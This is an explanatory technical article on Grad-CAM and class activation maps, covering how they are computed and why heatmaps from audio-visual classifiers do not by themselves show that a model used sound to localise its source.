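# Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence of what audio-visual classifiers attend to, and why they do not by themselves show sound localisation

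## What a heatmap over an image is said to show

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) draws a heatmap over an image that a neural network has classified. Warm colours mark the regions that, by the method's calculation, raised the network's score for a chosen label. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Grad-CAM* as a way to see why a network gave the answer it did, and designed it to work on existing networks without retraining. Researchers have since applied it and close variants to models that take in sound as well as pictures, where they often also treat the heatmap as evidence that the model has found the object making the sound.

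He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide a typical case in *Enhancing Audio-Visual Spiking Neural Networks through Semantic-Alignment and Cross-Modal Residual Learning*. They trained a classifier on still photographs, each paired with a four-second recording, in categories such as "dog bark". They then used Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, to draw heatmaps for two versions of the network, one with a module that passes information between the picture and the sound and one without it. The heat gathered on the dog's mouth in the first version and spread out in the second. They concluded that the full model combines the sound with the picture and so concentrates on the parts of the image that produce sound, while the reduced model fails to use the audio to guide its visual attention.

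Two heatmaps are limited evidence for that claim. The comparison varied the network but not the sound, since both versions received the same recording. A network that had learned only what barking dogs look like would probably also produce heat on the mouth.

Owens and Efros (2018), in *Audio-Visual Scene Analysis with Self-Supervised Multisensory Features*, used class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, to show the locations of sound sources in video. *Look, Listen, and Attend* (2020) presents similar maps as a sign that its models recognise the objects that make the sounds. Senocak, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Less Can Be More*, went further and argued that a simple audio-visual classifier can localise sound sources accurately, but they took their maps from an attention step between sound and image, not from Grad-CAM.

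### The parts of an audio-visual classifier

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. It slides each filter across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches the filter's pattern. The resulting grid of values is a feature map. A layer may have several hundred filters, each producing its own feature map. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, which lets them respond to more complicated patterns, progressing from edges to textures to something like an ear or a muzzle.

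The maps usually get coarser in later layers. In VGG, an older image network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has maps of 14 by 14 values. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart. A heatmap built from that layer therefore contains 196 numbers, which software stretches and smooths to fit the photograph. Much of the shape of the soft blobs in published figures comes from this stretching.

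The network outputs a number for each class, called the class score or logit. A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but Grad-CAM uses the score from before that step. The gradient of a score with respect to a value inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly and everything else at that layer stayed the same. A positive gradient for the "dog barking" score means that a small increase in the value would raise that score. Because gradients describe the effect of small changes, they may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing the dog from the picture. Grad-CAM uses gradients to decide how much weight to give each feature map for the class, then adds the weighted maps together.

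An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a network uses to summarise a whole image or sound clip. A network can be trained to give similar lists to a photograph of a dog and a recording of a bark, so that a program can match pictures to sounds by comparing their lists. But a summary of a whole picture does not necessarily preserve where things were in it. Malard, Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Spatial Grounding in Large Audio-Visual Retrieval Models*, found that spatial detail fades in the upper layers of such models as they condense each frame into one summary, while the middle layers still hold it.

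*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the simplest designs for a classifier of images and sound. One branch runs a few video frames through ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. The other runs a spectrogram, which is a picture of the sound with time along one side, frequency along the other and loudness as brightness, through a second ResNet-18. This second network is modified to accept one input channel instead of a photograph's three colour channels. Each branch produces an embedding. The model joins the two embeddings end to end, and a final layer turns the result into class scores. The joining step is called fusion, and other models do it earlier or in more elaborate ways.

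In this simple design the final layer is linear, so each class score is the sum of an image term, a sound term and a constant. Nothing in the image branch depends on the recording.

### Two meanings of sound localisation

Engineers who work on hearing aids or robots use "sound source localisation" for a task that needs no picture. Shao and Kanoulas (2026), in *Spatial Speech Perception Systems*, define it as estimating the direction or position of a source from the signals of a microphone array. The classical approach uses differences in arrival time. Sound from the left reaches the left microphone first, and with two microphones 20 centimetres apart the delay is at most about 0.6 milliseconds. A program can calculate the direction of the sound from that delay and the distance between the microphones.

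Visual sound source localisation instead outputs the pixels of the object that makes the sound. *Do We Need Sound for Sound Source Localization?* (Oya, Iwase and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two research communities use the same name for these two tasks, and that the visual version usually works from a single microphone. With one channel there are no arrival times to compare, so the model can use the sound to locate its source only indirectly, by recognising what kind of thing makes that sound and finding it in the picture, or by matching the sound's rhythm to something that moves. If a photograph shows two similar dogs and the recording contains one bark, the recording gives almost no information about which dog barked, and only a visible cue, such as an open mouth, can identify it.

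Some models do use two channels. *Telling Left from Right* (2020) describes one that learns to match differences between the left and right channels to positions in the video frame, and Owens and Efros also trained their network on stereo sound. Qian, Hu and colleagues note in *Multiple Sound Sources Localization from Coarse to Fine* (2020) that stereo recordings are harder to obtain, and most work on video does not use them.

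There is also some doubt about what counts as the source of a sound. Owens and Efros observe that a musician's lips, larynx and tuba could each be called the source, and they settle on motions that accompany the production of sound. He et al. wanted the heatmap to highlight the dog's mouth. A heatmap that does so can look precise by that standard but too narrow to an annotator who draws a box around the whole dog.

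### Five claims that one heatmap may have to carry

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog barking", the heatmap covers the dog, and the caption announces that the model localises the sound. A reader could take that picture as support for any of these:

1. Features that favour the class are active here.
2. The prediction depends on this region.
3. This region contains the sounding object.
4. The model chose the region because of the sound.
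5. The model reasoned from sound to source.

The claims in the list become more ambitious, but none follows from the one before it. Claim 3 is not about the model, since anyone could check it by marking the barking dog in the video and seeing whether the heat lies on the dog.

Suppose a network's image branch responds strongly to the dog's muzzle, in feature maps that count towards "dog barking". The heatmap highlights the muzzle, so claim 1 is true. But the recording is a loud, clean bark, and the sound branch alone puts "dog barking" far ahead of every other class. Covering the dog with a grey square leaves the output unchanged, so claim 2 is false. Peng and colleagues report that one kind of input often dominates the training of a joint model, for instance sound when the event is wind blowing and vision when it is someone drawing a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues make both claims about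 the map. They describe it as highlighting regions important for the prediction, but also as showing "where the model has to look" to make the decision, which assumes that the decision depends on those regions.

A classifier may also depend on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the source of the sound. If most of the barking clips in the training data come from back gardens, it may come to rely on lawn and fence. Hiding those would then make the score collapse, even though the dog that barked is elsewhere in the frame, in an area with no heat. In a milder case, Oya and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for an ordinary image classifier and found heat on objects such as a china cabinet. Cabinets do not make sounds, but the classifier may well have based its label on the cabinet, since "china cabinet" is one of the labels it had learned.

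The step from claim 3 to claim 4 probably matters most for published heatmaps. If a photograph shows one large dog in the middle and the recording contains a bark, any network that can find dogs will mark the sounding object, even one with no audio input. Juanola, Morais and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Silence and Noise for Visual Sound Source Localization* that the usual test videos are much like this, with the source in the foreground and near the centre. Models then gain little from using the audio, and tend to pick out the object whatever the sound.

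In the plain classifier that Peng and colleagues describe, each label's score is the sum of a sound term and an image term, so the sound cannot alter how the score responds to the picture. For the label "dog barking", the Grad-CAM map over a given image will be identical whether the sound is a bark, a piano or silence. The sound can only affect which label scores highest, and so which label's map a researcher decides to draw.

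In other models, the sound does determine where the heat appears. According to Juanola and colleagues, many systems built for visual localisation compare the embedding of the sound with the image features at each grid position and colour each position by its similarity. In a well-trained system, a bark highlights the dog in a photograph, and a guitar recording highlights the guitar in the same photograph. Claim 4 is then true. Claim 5 is stronger, because a comparison like this only matches a kind of sound with a kind of thing. If the photograph shows two dogs, one barking and one asleep, the system may well highlight both. A person would recognise the bark, reason that a barking dog opens its mouth, see that the dog on the left has its mouth shut, and conclude that the other one barked. Claim 5 is that something similar happened inside the model.

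The maps of He and colleagues bear directly on claim 1, but their conclusion is claim 4. Owens and Efros have a stronger case. They trained their network to tell whether a soundtrack was in step with its video or shifted by a few seconds. Both versions used the same pictures, so the network had to use the sound to tell them apart. They also present it as a hypothesis, not a finding, that the patches with the strongest response are the likely sources. Even so, a network could find mouths by sight and only then check their timing against the audio. Its strongest responses were to faces and moving mouths, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with one in which the network used the sound to locate the source.

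### What "attends to" can mean

Researchers often write that the model "attends to" the dog without specifying which of these claims they mean. The phrase has at least three technical meanings, besides the everyday one of a person looking at something on purpose.

"Attention" sometimes means only the high values in a Grad-CAM map. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026), for example, uses "attention maps" for the output of Grad-CAM and a related method applied to a convolutional network based on ResNet-34, a standard design with no attention layers. Owens and Efros likewise call their class activation map the network's learned attention map.

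In a transformer, attention is a specific operation. The network cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. At each attention layer, a token gathers information from the other tokens by taking a weighted average, and the weights in that average are called attention weights. They need not relate to any class. A large weight means that information flowed from one token to another at that layer, but it doesn't show what the information was or whether later layers used it.

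The remaining reading is dependence, in the sense of claim 2: change the region and the output changes.

Malard and colleagues examined the attention weights that PE-AV, a large model for matching videos with sounds, uses to condense each frame into a single summary. The weights were broad and fell mostly on a few unusual tokens in which the network had stored information about the whole scene. A heavy weight on a patch of sky may therefore reflect what the network stores in that token and have little to do with the sky. Malard and colleagues warn that such maps "should not be interpreted as localization maps". Gradients of the match between sound and video were also diffuse in the same model, and no better at locating sounds. When they added and trained new layers that set the weights by comparing the sound with each patch, the attention maps did settle on the sounding regions, so whether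 attention weights indicate the source depends on which comparison produced them.

He et al. mix all of these readings in discussing their dog example. Their network has attention layers that relate the sound to the picture, but their heatmap comes from Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients and does not show the weights of those layers. They describe the heat as visual attention and say that it makes the classification more accurate, which is a claim about dependence.

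## Computing a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), a simpler method that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM works on only one kind of network, in which the heatmap divides the class score exactly among the regions of the image. Grad-CAM also works on other networks, but there the division is usually only approximate.

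### Class activation mapping

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Global average pooling averages all the values in each feature map of the last convolutional layer, so a 14 by 14 grid becomes one number. For each class, the linear layer multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the products. If one feature map responds to dogs' muzzles and another to piano keys, the class "dog" will probably have a positive weight for the first and a zero or negative weight for the second.

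Write Aᵏ for feature map number k, Aᵏᵢⱼ for its value in row i and column j, Z for the number of positions in the grid, and wₖᶜ for the weight between map k and class c. The score of class c is:

yᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The formula contains only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the two sums can change places. Instead of averaging each map and then weighting the averages, one can weight and add the maps at each position and take the average at the end:

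yᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏᵢⱼ )

The expression in brackets has one value for each position, and this grid of values is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, so each cell shows how much its position raised or lowered the score. A linear layer usually also adds a constant that is not tied to any position. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

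Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

Many networks do not end this way. VGG has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, the pooling step and one linear layer, then trained the network further on 1.3 million images. The rebuilt network's highest-scoring label was wrong for 33.4% of images, compared with 31.2% for the original. The map also describes the rebuilt network rather than the original, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing model.

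### From output weights to gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the rebuilding by using gradients in place of the missing weights. Their first equation gives the channel weight of feature map k for class c:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The term ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the gradient of the class score with respect to one value in the map. The equation averages these gradients over all positions. The second equation combines the maps:

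Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone.

On a network built for CAM, these equations give the CAM map again. Raising one value Aᵏᵢⱼ by a small amount raises the average of its map by 1/Z of that amount, and so raises the score by wₖᶜ/Z of it. The gradient is therefore wₖᶜ/Z at every position, and the average of identical numbers is that same number, so αₖᶜ = wₖᶜ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling for display removes that constant. (Selvaraju and colleagues call the two weights equal in their main text and mention the constant only in an appendix. In the formula of Zhou and colleagues, which adds up each feature map without dividing by Z, they are exactly equal.)

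In other networks, the cells of the map need not add up to the score, even before the ReLU. Gradient times activation equals the true contribution only where the score is proportional to the activation. If a network squares a single activation to get its score, an activation of 3 gives a score of 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times activation is 18. The gradients can also differ between positions, and averaging them can then highlight regions that the score does not depend on. Several later variants try to fix this.

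### The procedure

To make a map for one image, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the input through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a score, usually that of the top class, before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities).
3. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every value in the feature maps.
4. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its channel weight.
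5. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add the results.
6. Replace negative values with zero.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
8. Divide by the largest value, so that the heat runs from 0 to 1.
9. Turn the values into colours and lay them over the image.

Computing the map takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a tutorial for the Keras programming library, implements steps 3 to 6 and the rescaling in a short function and applies it to a photograph of an African elephant. The tutorial colours the small grid before enlarging it, so the enlargement blends colours instead of heat values and can produce shades that are not on the colour scale.

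Suppose a photograph has a dog at the top left and a piano at the bottom right, and the last layer has two 2×2 feature maps, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to pianos. The gradient of the "dog" score is 0.5 in every cell of the dog map and −0.25 in every cell of the piano map. Each channel's weight is its average gradient, so the weights are 0.5 and −0.25.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
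|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature map, A¹ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano feature map, A² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A¹ times 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² times −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rest of this network is linear and adds no constant, the score for "dog" is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The four cells of the raw sum also add up to 1.5. The finished map has a single hot cell with the value 1, and a reader cannot recover the score or the piano's effect from it.

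### What the steps discard

The ReLU removes negative values, which are evidence against the class. Removing the piano from the picture raises the score for "dog" from 1.5 to 2 but leaves the finished map unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step because they wanted only the features that favour the class, and they expected negative regions to belong to other objects. When they left it out, the share of ImageNet photographs on which the method failed to box the labelled object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports keeping the ReLU for finding objects, but the discarded values may be more useful for understanding why "dog" scored so low.

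Selvaraju and colleagues recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients, which highlights the regions whose removal would raise the score. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and only the piano is highlighted. Software differs in whether it applies the ReLU by default. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, leaves it off in its Grad-CAM function and returns both positive and negative values, according to its *Layer Attribution* documentation.

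Because the ReLU comes after the addition, positive and negative evidence can also cancel within a cell. Suppose the dog sits behind the piano, so that both patterns fall in the same cell, and the piano's activation there is 10. The cell's sum is 2 − 2.5, which is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the dog's map shows nothing there. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) reports a related loss of useful signal in two architectures whose feature maps can contain negative values, and proposes applying the ReLU to the maps before adding them.

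Rescaling removes information about how strong the evidence is. If the dog's activation in the original layout were 0.4 instead of 4, the raw sum would be 0.2 at the top left and −0.5 at the bottom right, and the score for "dog" would be −0.3. After the ReLU and the division by the largest value, the map would be the same as before, with the dog's cell at full strength. In the Keras tutorial, the elephant scores 9.86 and a chow in another photograph scores 4.61, but the brightest cell in each map is equally red.

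Selvaraju and colleagues produced a more extreme case by altering a photograph of a dog and a cat, with changes too small to see, until VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, and it suggests that features favouring "boxer" were still active there. A clear, well-placed heatmap can therefore accompany a class to which the network gives almost no probability.

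*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found raw Grad-CAM values so close to zero that rescaling them became numerically unreliable. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), some maps were zero everywhere, and the researchers discarded those cases from their analysis. If a paper shows only coloured overlays, readers cannot tell a strong map from a faint one that rescaling has amplified.

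The method of rescaling matters too. Code in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, subtracts the map's smallest value and then divides by the largest remaining value. The subtraction changes nothing if the smallest value is already zero, but it makes zeros positive in a map that still has negative values, such as the default output of Captum. The raw sum in the example would become 1 at the top left, 0.2 in the two empty cells and 0 on the piano, so the empty cells would show heat even though they contributed nothing.

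The map is usually enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells and gives the blobs their soft edges. In the example, the heat halfway between the hot cell and a cold neighbour is 0.5, though the network did not compute a value at that point.

To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to individual pixels. The combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, can show the stripes of a tiger cat, but that detail comes from Guided Backpropagation. On its own, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for the cat as for the dog beside it.

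### Reading the finished map

The grid is often coarser than VGG's 14 by 14. ResNet-50, a common choice for the image branch of an audio-visual model, ends with 7 by 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels across. A grid this coarse can miss thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for training a network to outline objects, the network missed some bicycles, and they suspected that even 14 by 14 cells were too few for such narrow shapes. A violin bow or the neck of a guitar could cause the same problem.

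A hot cell also draws on much more of the photograph than the square it covers. The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the input that can affect it, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring values in the layer's input. The first filters of VGG-16 are three values wide and work on single pixels, so each of those layers adds 2 pixels. In the last block, where neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart, each layer adds 32. The total is 196 pixels, so a cell near the centre of a 224-pixel photograph can respond to about three quarters of the picture. For ResNet-50, the code library *receptive field* lists 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the photograph.

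*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve from the centre of that region, and that only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has much effect. Heat on a dog's muzzle therefore usually reflects something near the muzzle. But the cell may also have responded to the dog's body or the lawn behind it, and the overlay would look the same.

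Many published maps use the jet colour scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Red marks the highest value in that one map, and blue marks values near zero. Because of the ReLU, blue regions include both those that made no difference and those that counted against the class.

Readers can compare the shape of the heat in two maps, but they can compare its amount only if both maps use the same scale. In the pair of dog maps that He and colleagues published, the heat is tighter in the first map. If each map was scaled separately, as in the usual code, the tighter heat does not mean that the first map's network had stronger evidence on the dog's mouth.

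The calculation fairly directly supports claim 1, that features favouring the class are active in the hot region. But it does so only to the extent that the average gradient summarises well how the network uses each feature map.

### How well the original maps located objects

Selvaraju and colleagues tested a version of claim 3 without sound by checking whether the heat fell on the right object. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and an ordinary VGG-16 network. For each predicted class, they kept the cells with at least 15% of the maximum heat and drew a box around the largest connected patch. An answer counted as correct only if the label was right and the box overlapped an annotator's box well enough.

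Grad-CAM failed on 56.51% of the images and CAM on 57.20% when only the network's highest-scoring label counted. When any of the five highest-scoring labels could count, CAM failed less often, on 45.14% of the images compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's small lead on the first measure probably comes from better labels, not better maps. The unmodified VGG mislabelled 30.38% of images, against 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM. Among images with a correct first label, Grad-CAM's box was good enough in about 62% and CAM's in about 64%. Grad-CAM's main advantage was reaching nearly the same accuracy without changing the network.

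The ImageNet test also rarely penalises a map for highlighting objects of other classes because, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, most ImageNet photographs contain only one of the labelled classes. When they ignored the sign of every gradient, the failure rate fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, in the same simpler set-up they used for the test without the ReLU. In the dog-and-piano example, this change would give the piano a quarter of the full heat in the map for "dog".

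Their second test was a modified pointing game. In the original game, a method is given the correct label and scores a hit if the hottest point of its map lies on an object of that kind. Selvaraju and colleagues instead used the classifier's top five labels, some of them wrong, and let each method reject a label if the maximum of its map was below a threshold. Rejecting a label for an object absent from the picture also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an earlier method that traces a class score back through the network, scored 60.30%.

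The result therefore reflects both the ability to point to an object and the ability to recognise when it is absent. The second depends on the map's raw maximum, which rescaling removes before readers see the figure. Neither test involved sound, and both measured agreement with human annotations, not whether the network needed the highlighted region. Selvaraju and colleagues tested that need separately by covering parts of the image, and they also studied how much the maps helped people judge a model.

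### How researchers use these maps now

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still widely used. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that develop or analyse maps of this family. Most methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change how they compute the weights, which layer they use, or how they evaluate the result. Some use no gradients and instead measure how the score changes when they mask the image or remove a feature map. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM-style methods remain the fastest and most convenient first check on a model, though slower methods often do better on faithfulness or localisation.

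*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that researchers often use Grad-CAM because it works with existing networks and adds little computation, but warns that it may highlight background or flaws in the image.

Papers often leave out details that readers need to judge a map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to transformers, and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted the calculation. Eshghi and colleagues ask researchers to report the model and layer, the exact score, the normalisation and any threshold. Reporting each map's raw maximum would also help readers tell a strong response from a faint one that normalisation has stretched to full red.

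## Choosing the score, the layer and the input in a classifier of images and sound

Making a Grad-CAM map for an ordinary image classifier means choosing a class and a layer. For a classifier that takes sound too, it also means choosing between two branches, often among several video frames, and sometimes between class scores and other outputs. These choices, along with how the model combines images and sound, determine whether different audio could change the heatmap.

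### Which score to differentiate

Grad-CAM is usually applied to a class score, but networks that learn from unlabelled video often have a match score instead, which rises when the picture and the sound seem to belong together. The features that raise this score depend on the mismatched pairs in the training data. Qian and colleagues paired the sound of one video with an image from another. A network can often spot such pairs by recognising the setting. Owens and Efros make this point about an earlier model of the same kind, noting that a single frame may show whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. If the network relies on the setting, a heatmap that highlights a lawn correctly shows what affected the score, even if the lawn made no sound.

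Owens and Efros's task, which shifts soundtracks by 2.0 to 5.8 seconds, removes that shortcut but is hard. Their network was right on 59.9% of new clips, compared with 50% for guessing, and people scored 66.6% on a version with longer clips. Many of the sounds came from off screen, so the network's strongest responses may be more reliable than its average. A map of this score still needs cautious reading.

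Some networks output only an embedding. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (2020) notes that these networks provide no suitable gradient at test time, so it stores channel weights from the training images and looks them up through the embeddings. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) uses an embedding in place of Grad-CAM's class label. If that embedding has a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, the method reduces to ordinary Grad-CAM.

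In an audio-visual network, the embedding of the sound can take the place of the class label. Wu, Fuentes and colleagues (2022) used this idea in RCGrad, a system presented in *How to Listen?*. They trained an image network and an audio network to give a video frame and its soundtrack similar embeddings. To make a map, they started the backward pass at the image embedding and fed in the entire audio embedding. This is equivalent to differentiating the dot product of the two embeddings (the sum of the products of matching entries) while holding the audio embedding fixed. A different sound gives different gradients, so the map can change even though the image network never receives the sound.

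### Which layer, branch and frame

Grad-CAM needs a layer that still has a grid of positions. If a model reduces the image and the sound to one embedding each before fusing them, the grid is gone by then, so an image heatmap has to come from the image branch. If the model adds the sound earlier, while the grid remains, the researcher can choose a layer before or after that point, and the sound can affect the two resulting heatmaps differently.

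The choice of layer also affects the heatmap. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* describes a test with two speakers' spectrograms side by side in one input. In the last layer's Grad-CAM map, the left half had 76.30% of the heat when the target was the speaker on the left and 19.57% when it was the speaker on the right. In the first layer's map, the shares were 50.36% and 53.29%, so changing the target speaker made little difference.

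That example covers one pair of speakers, and another test in the same work gave the last layer no clear advantage. The researchers hid the hottest parts of many spectrograms and measured the loss in accuracy. Grad-CAM scored 10.14 at the first layer and 10.12 at the last (higher is better). They suspect that this test favours early layers, whose finer maps cover more speech and less silence. The last layer therefore seems the better default for distinguishing between classes, but not necessarily for showing fine detail.

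RCGrad takes its map from the first normalisation layer in the last block of its image network, a ResNet. In a standard ResNet block, a shortcut carries information past that layer and adds it afterwards. The map therefore describes only part of what reaches the image embedding.

A model may also have several branches, each of which could supply a map. *Weakly Supervised Visual-Auditory Fixation Prediction with Multigranularity Perception* (2021), which predicts where people look in videos, trains separate classifiers on single images, on images with motion and on images with sound. It makes a class activation map from each classifier and combines the maps, giving less weight to those with low classification confidence. An overlay of the combined map would not show which classifier produced the heat on a given object, so the separate maps are more informative about the role of sound.

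The choice of frame can determine whether the sounding event is visible. In experiments on AudioSet, a large collection of video clips with sound labels, Qian and colleagues paired a ten-second recording with one randomly selected frame. The labels identify the sounds in a clip but not when they occur, so a frame from a barking clip may show a dog with its mouth shut, several seconds before the bark.

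Wu and colleagues also used single frames, chosen at random in training and from the middle of the clip in one of their tests. In a street scene with a large parked vehicle and a moving one, RCGrad's heatmap highlighted the parked vehicle, although the sound came from the moving one. They attributed this to the lack of motion information.

Readers can compare the strength of maps from different frames only if the maps share a scale. Owens and Efros rescaled each image separately in one figure, because the values varied widely, and used a common scale in another. For the second figure, they also removed by hand the frames in which the only response was to a face. Both figures show the strongest responses in a collection, so neither shows how the map looks on a typical frame.

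### When the score is a sum of an image term and a sound term

For the simplest fusion, joined embeddings followed by one linear layer, write v for the image embedding, s for the audio embedding, u and w for the weights that the layer gives them for class c, and b for a constant. The class score is:

yᶜ = u · v + w · s + b

Grad-CAM needs the gradient of this score with respect to each value Aᵏᵢⱼ in the image feature maps. A small change in an image feature changes u · v but leaves w · s and b as they were, so:

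∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ = ∂(u · v)/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The right-hand side of the equation for the gradient does not contain the sound, and the feature maps come from the picture alone. Grad-CAM computes its map from the gradient and the feature maps, so the map does not depend on the recording.

In the example with a dog at the top left and a piano at the bottom right, the picture contributed 1.5 to the score for "dog". Suppose a bark adds 8.5 and a piano recording subtracts 3. The score is then 10 with the bark and −1.5 with the piano recording. In both cases, the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25 and the raw heat on the dog is 2. The two maps are identical before rescaling, so rescaling is not the reason they match.

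Peng and colleagues used this split to study training, but it also applies to current models. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for joined embeddings and for a variant in which both branches share one final layer. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) also uses joined embeddings and one linear layer for its audio-visual classifier, and splits the score into audio and visual parts. For any such model, a heatmap of the class score cannot be evidence that the recording led the model to the highlighted region.

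The result holds for the class score but not for the probability computed from it. If the output is a single yes-or-no probability p, its gradient is the score's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.00005 with the bark, where the score is 10, and about 0.15 with the piano, where the score is −1.5. The raw map is therefore about 3,300 times fainter with the bark than with the piano, but its shape is the same, so rescaling hides the difference.

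When several classes compete for probability, the shape of the heatmap can also change. The gradient of the "dog" probability subtracts the gradients of the rival classes' scores, each in proportion to that rival's probability. A piano recording raises the probability of "piano" and a meow raises that of "cat", so the subtracted gradients differ between the two recordings. The gradient of the training loss changes in the same way. Someone who differentiates a probability could see the heat move when the sound changes and conclude that the sound guides the image branch, when it has only changed which classes compete with "dog". Such a comparison also has to keep the label fixed.

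Sound can still shape the image branch during training. The loss depends on both terms, so what the network learns from a picture depends partly on how well the sound already predicts the label. In *Learning Sight from Sound*, Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017) used sound only to supply the training labels. They sorted the soundtracks of a large video collection into 30 groups by acoustic similarity and trained a network to predict the group from a single frame. To make heatmaps, they rebuilt the network for class activation mapping. The map for a group dominated by speech often marked faces, and the map for flowing water marked waterfalls.

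Their network chose the right group for 15.8% of test images, compared with 6.6% for always guessing the most common group. The maps show which visible things are associated with a kind of sound, and an object can receive heat while it is silent. The researchers listened to the clips that most strongly activated the network's object detectors and heard the object in 43.7% of them.

This also suggests another explanation for the maps from He and colleagues, who report heat on a motorcycle's engine as well as on the dog's mouth. The version of their network with the extra module may have learned better image features for engines and mouths during training. If so, the heat could stay there whatever recording the network was given.

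### When the sound can reweight the image features

Many models combine the two inputs in a way that cannot be separated into an image term plus a sound term. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) uses one input to compute a multiplier and an offset for each entry in the other input's embedding. Gated fusion multiplies embedding entries by numbers between 0 and 1. If a score contains the product of an image value and a sound value, the gradient of that product with respect to the image value is the sound value, so the gradient does depend on the recording. Yu and colleagues could not separate the two inputs' contributions in these models, and measured accuracy with one input alone by replacing the other with zeros.

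Joined embeddings can behave in the same way if more than one layer follows them. The match network of Qian and colleagues joins an image embedding and an audio embedding of 512 numbers each, then applies two layers. If there is a ReLU between those layers, as is usual, the sound can switch an intermediate unit on or off, and a unit that is off passes no gradient back to the image. Knowing that a model concatenates its embeddings is therefore not enough to tell whether the sound can affect the map.

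In all these designs the image branch itself still works without the sound, so the feature maps are fixed once the picture is. Only the channel weights can respond:

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ(s) Aᵏᵢⱼ )

Each weight αₖ(s) is one number for the whole picture, so two positions with the same value in every feature map have the same weighted sum and receive equal heat under any sound.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and each has an activation of 4 in the dog feature map. A weight of 0.5 gives both dogs a heat value of 2. If another recording lowers the weight to 0.1, both values drop to 0.4, but after rescaling the heatmap looks the same as before.

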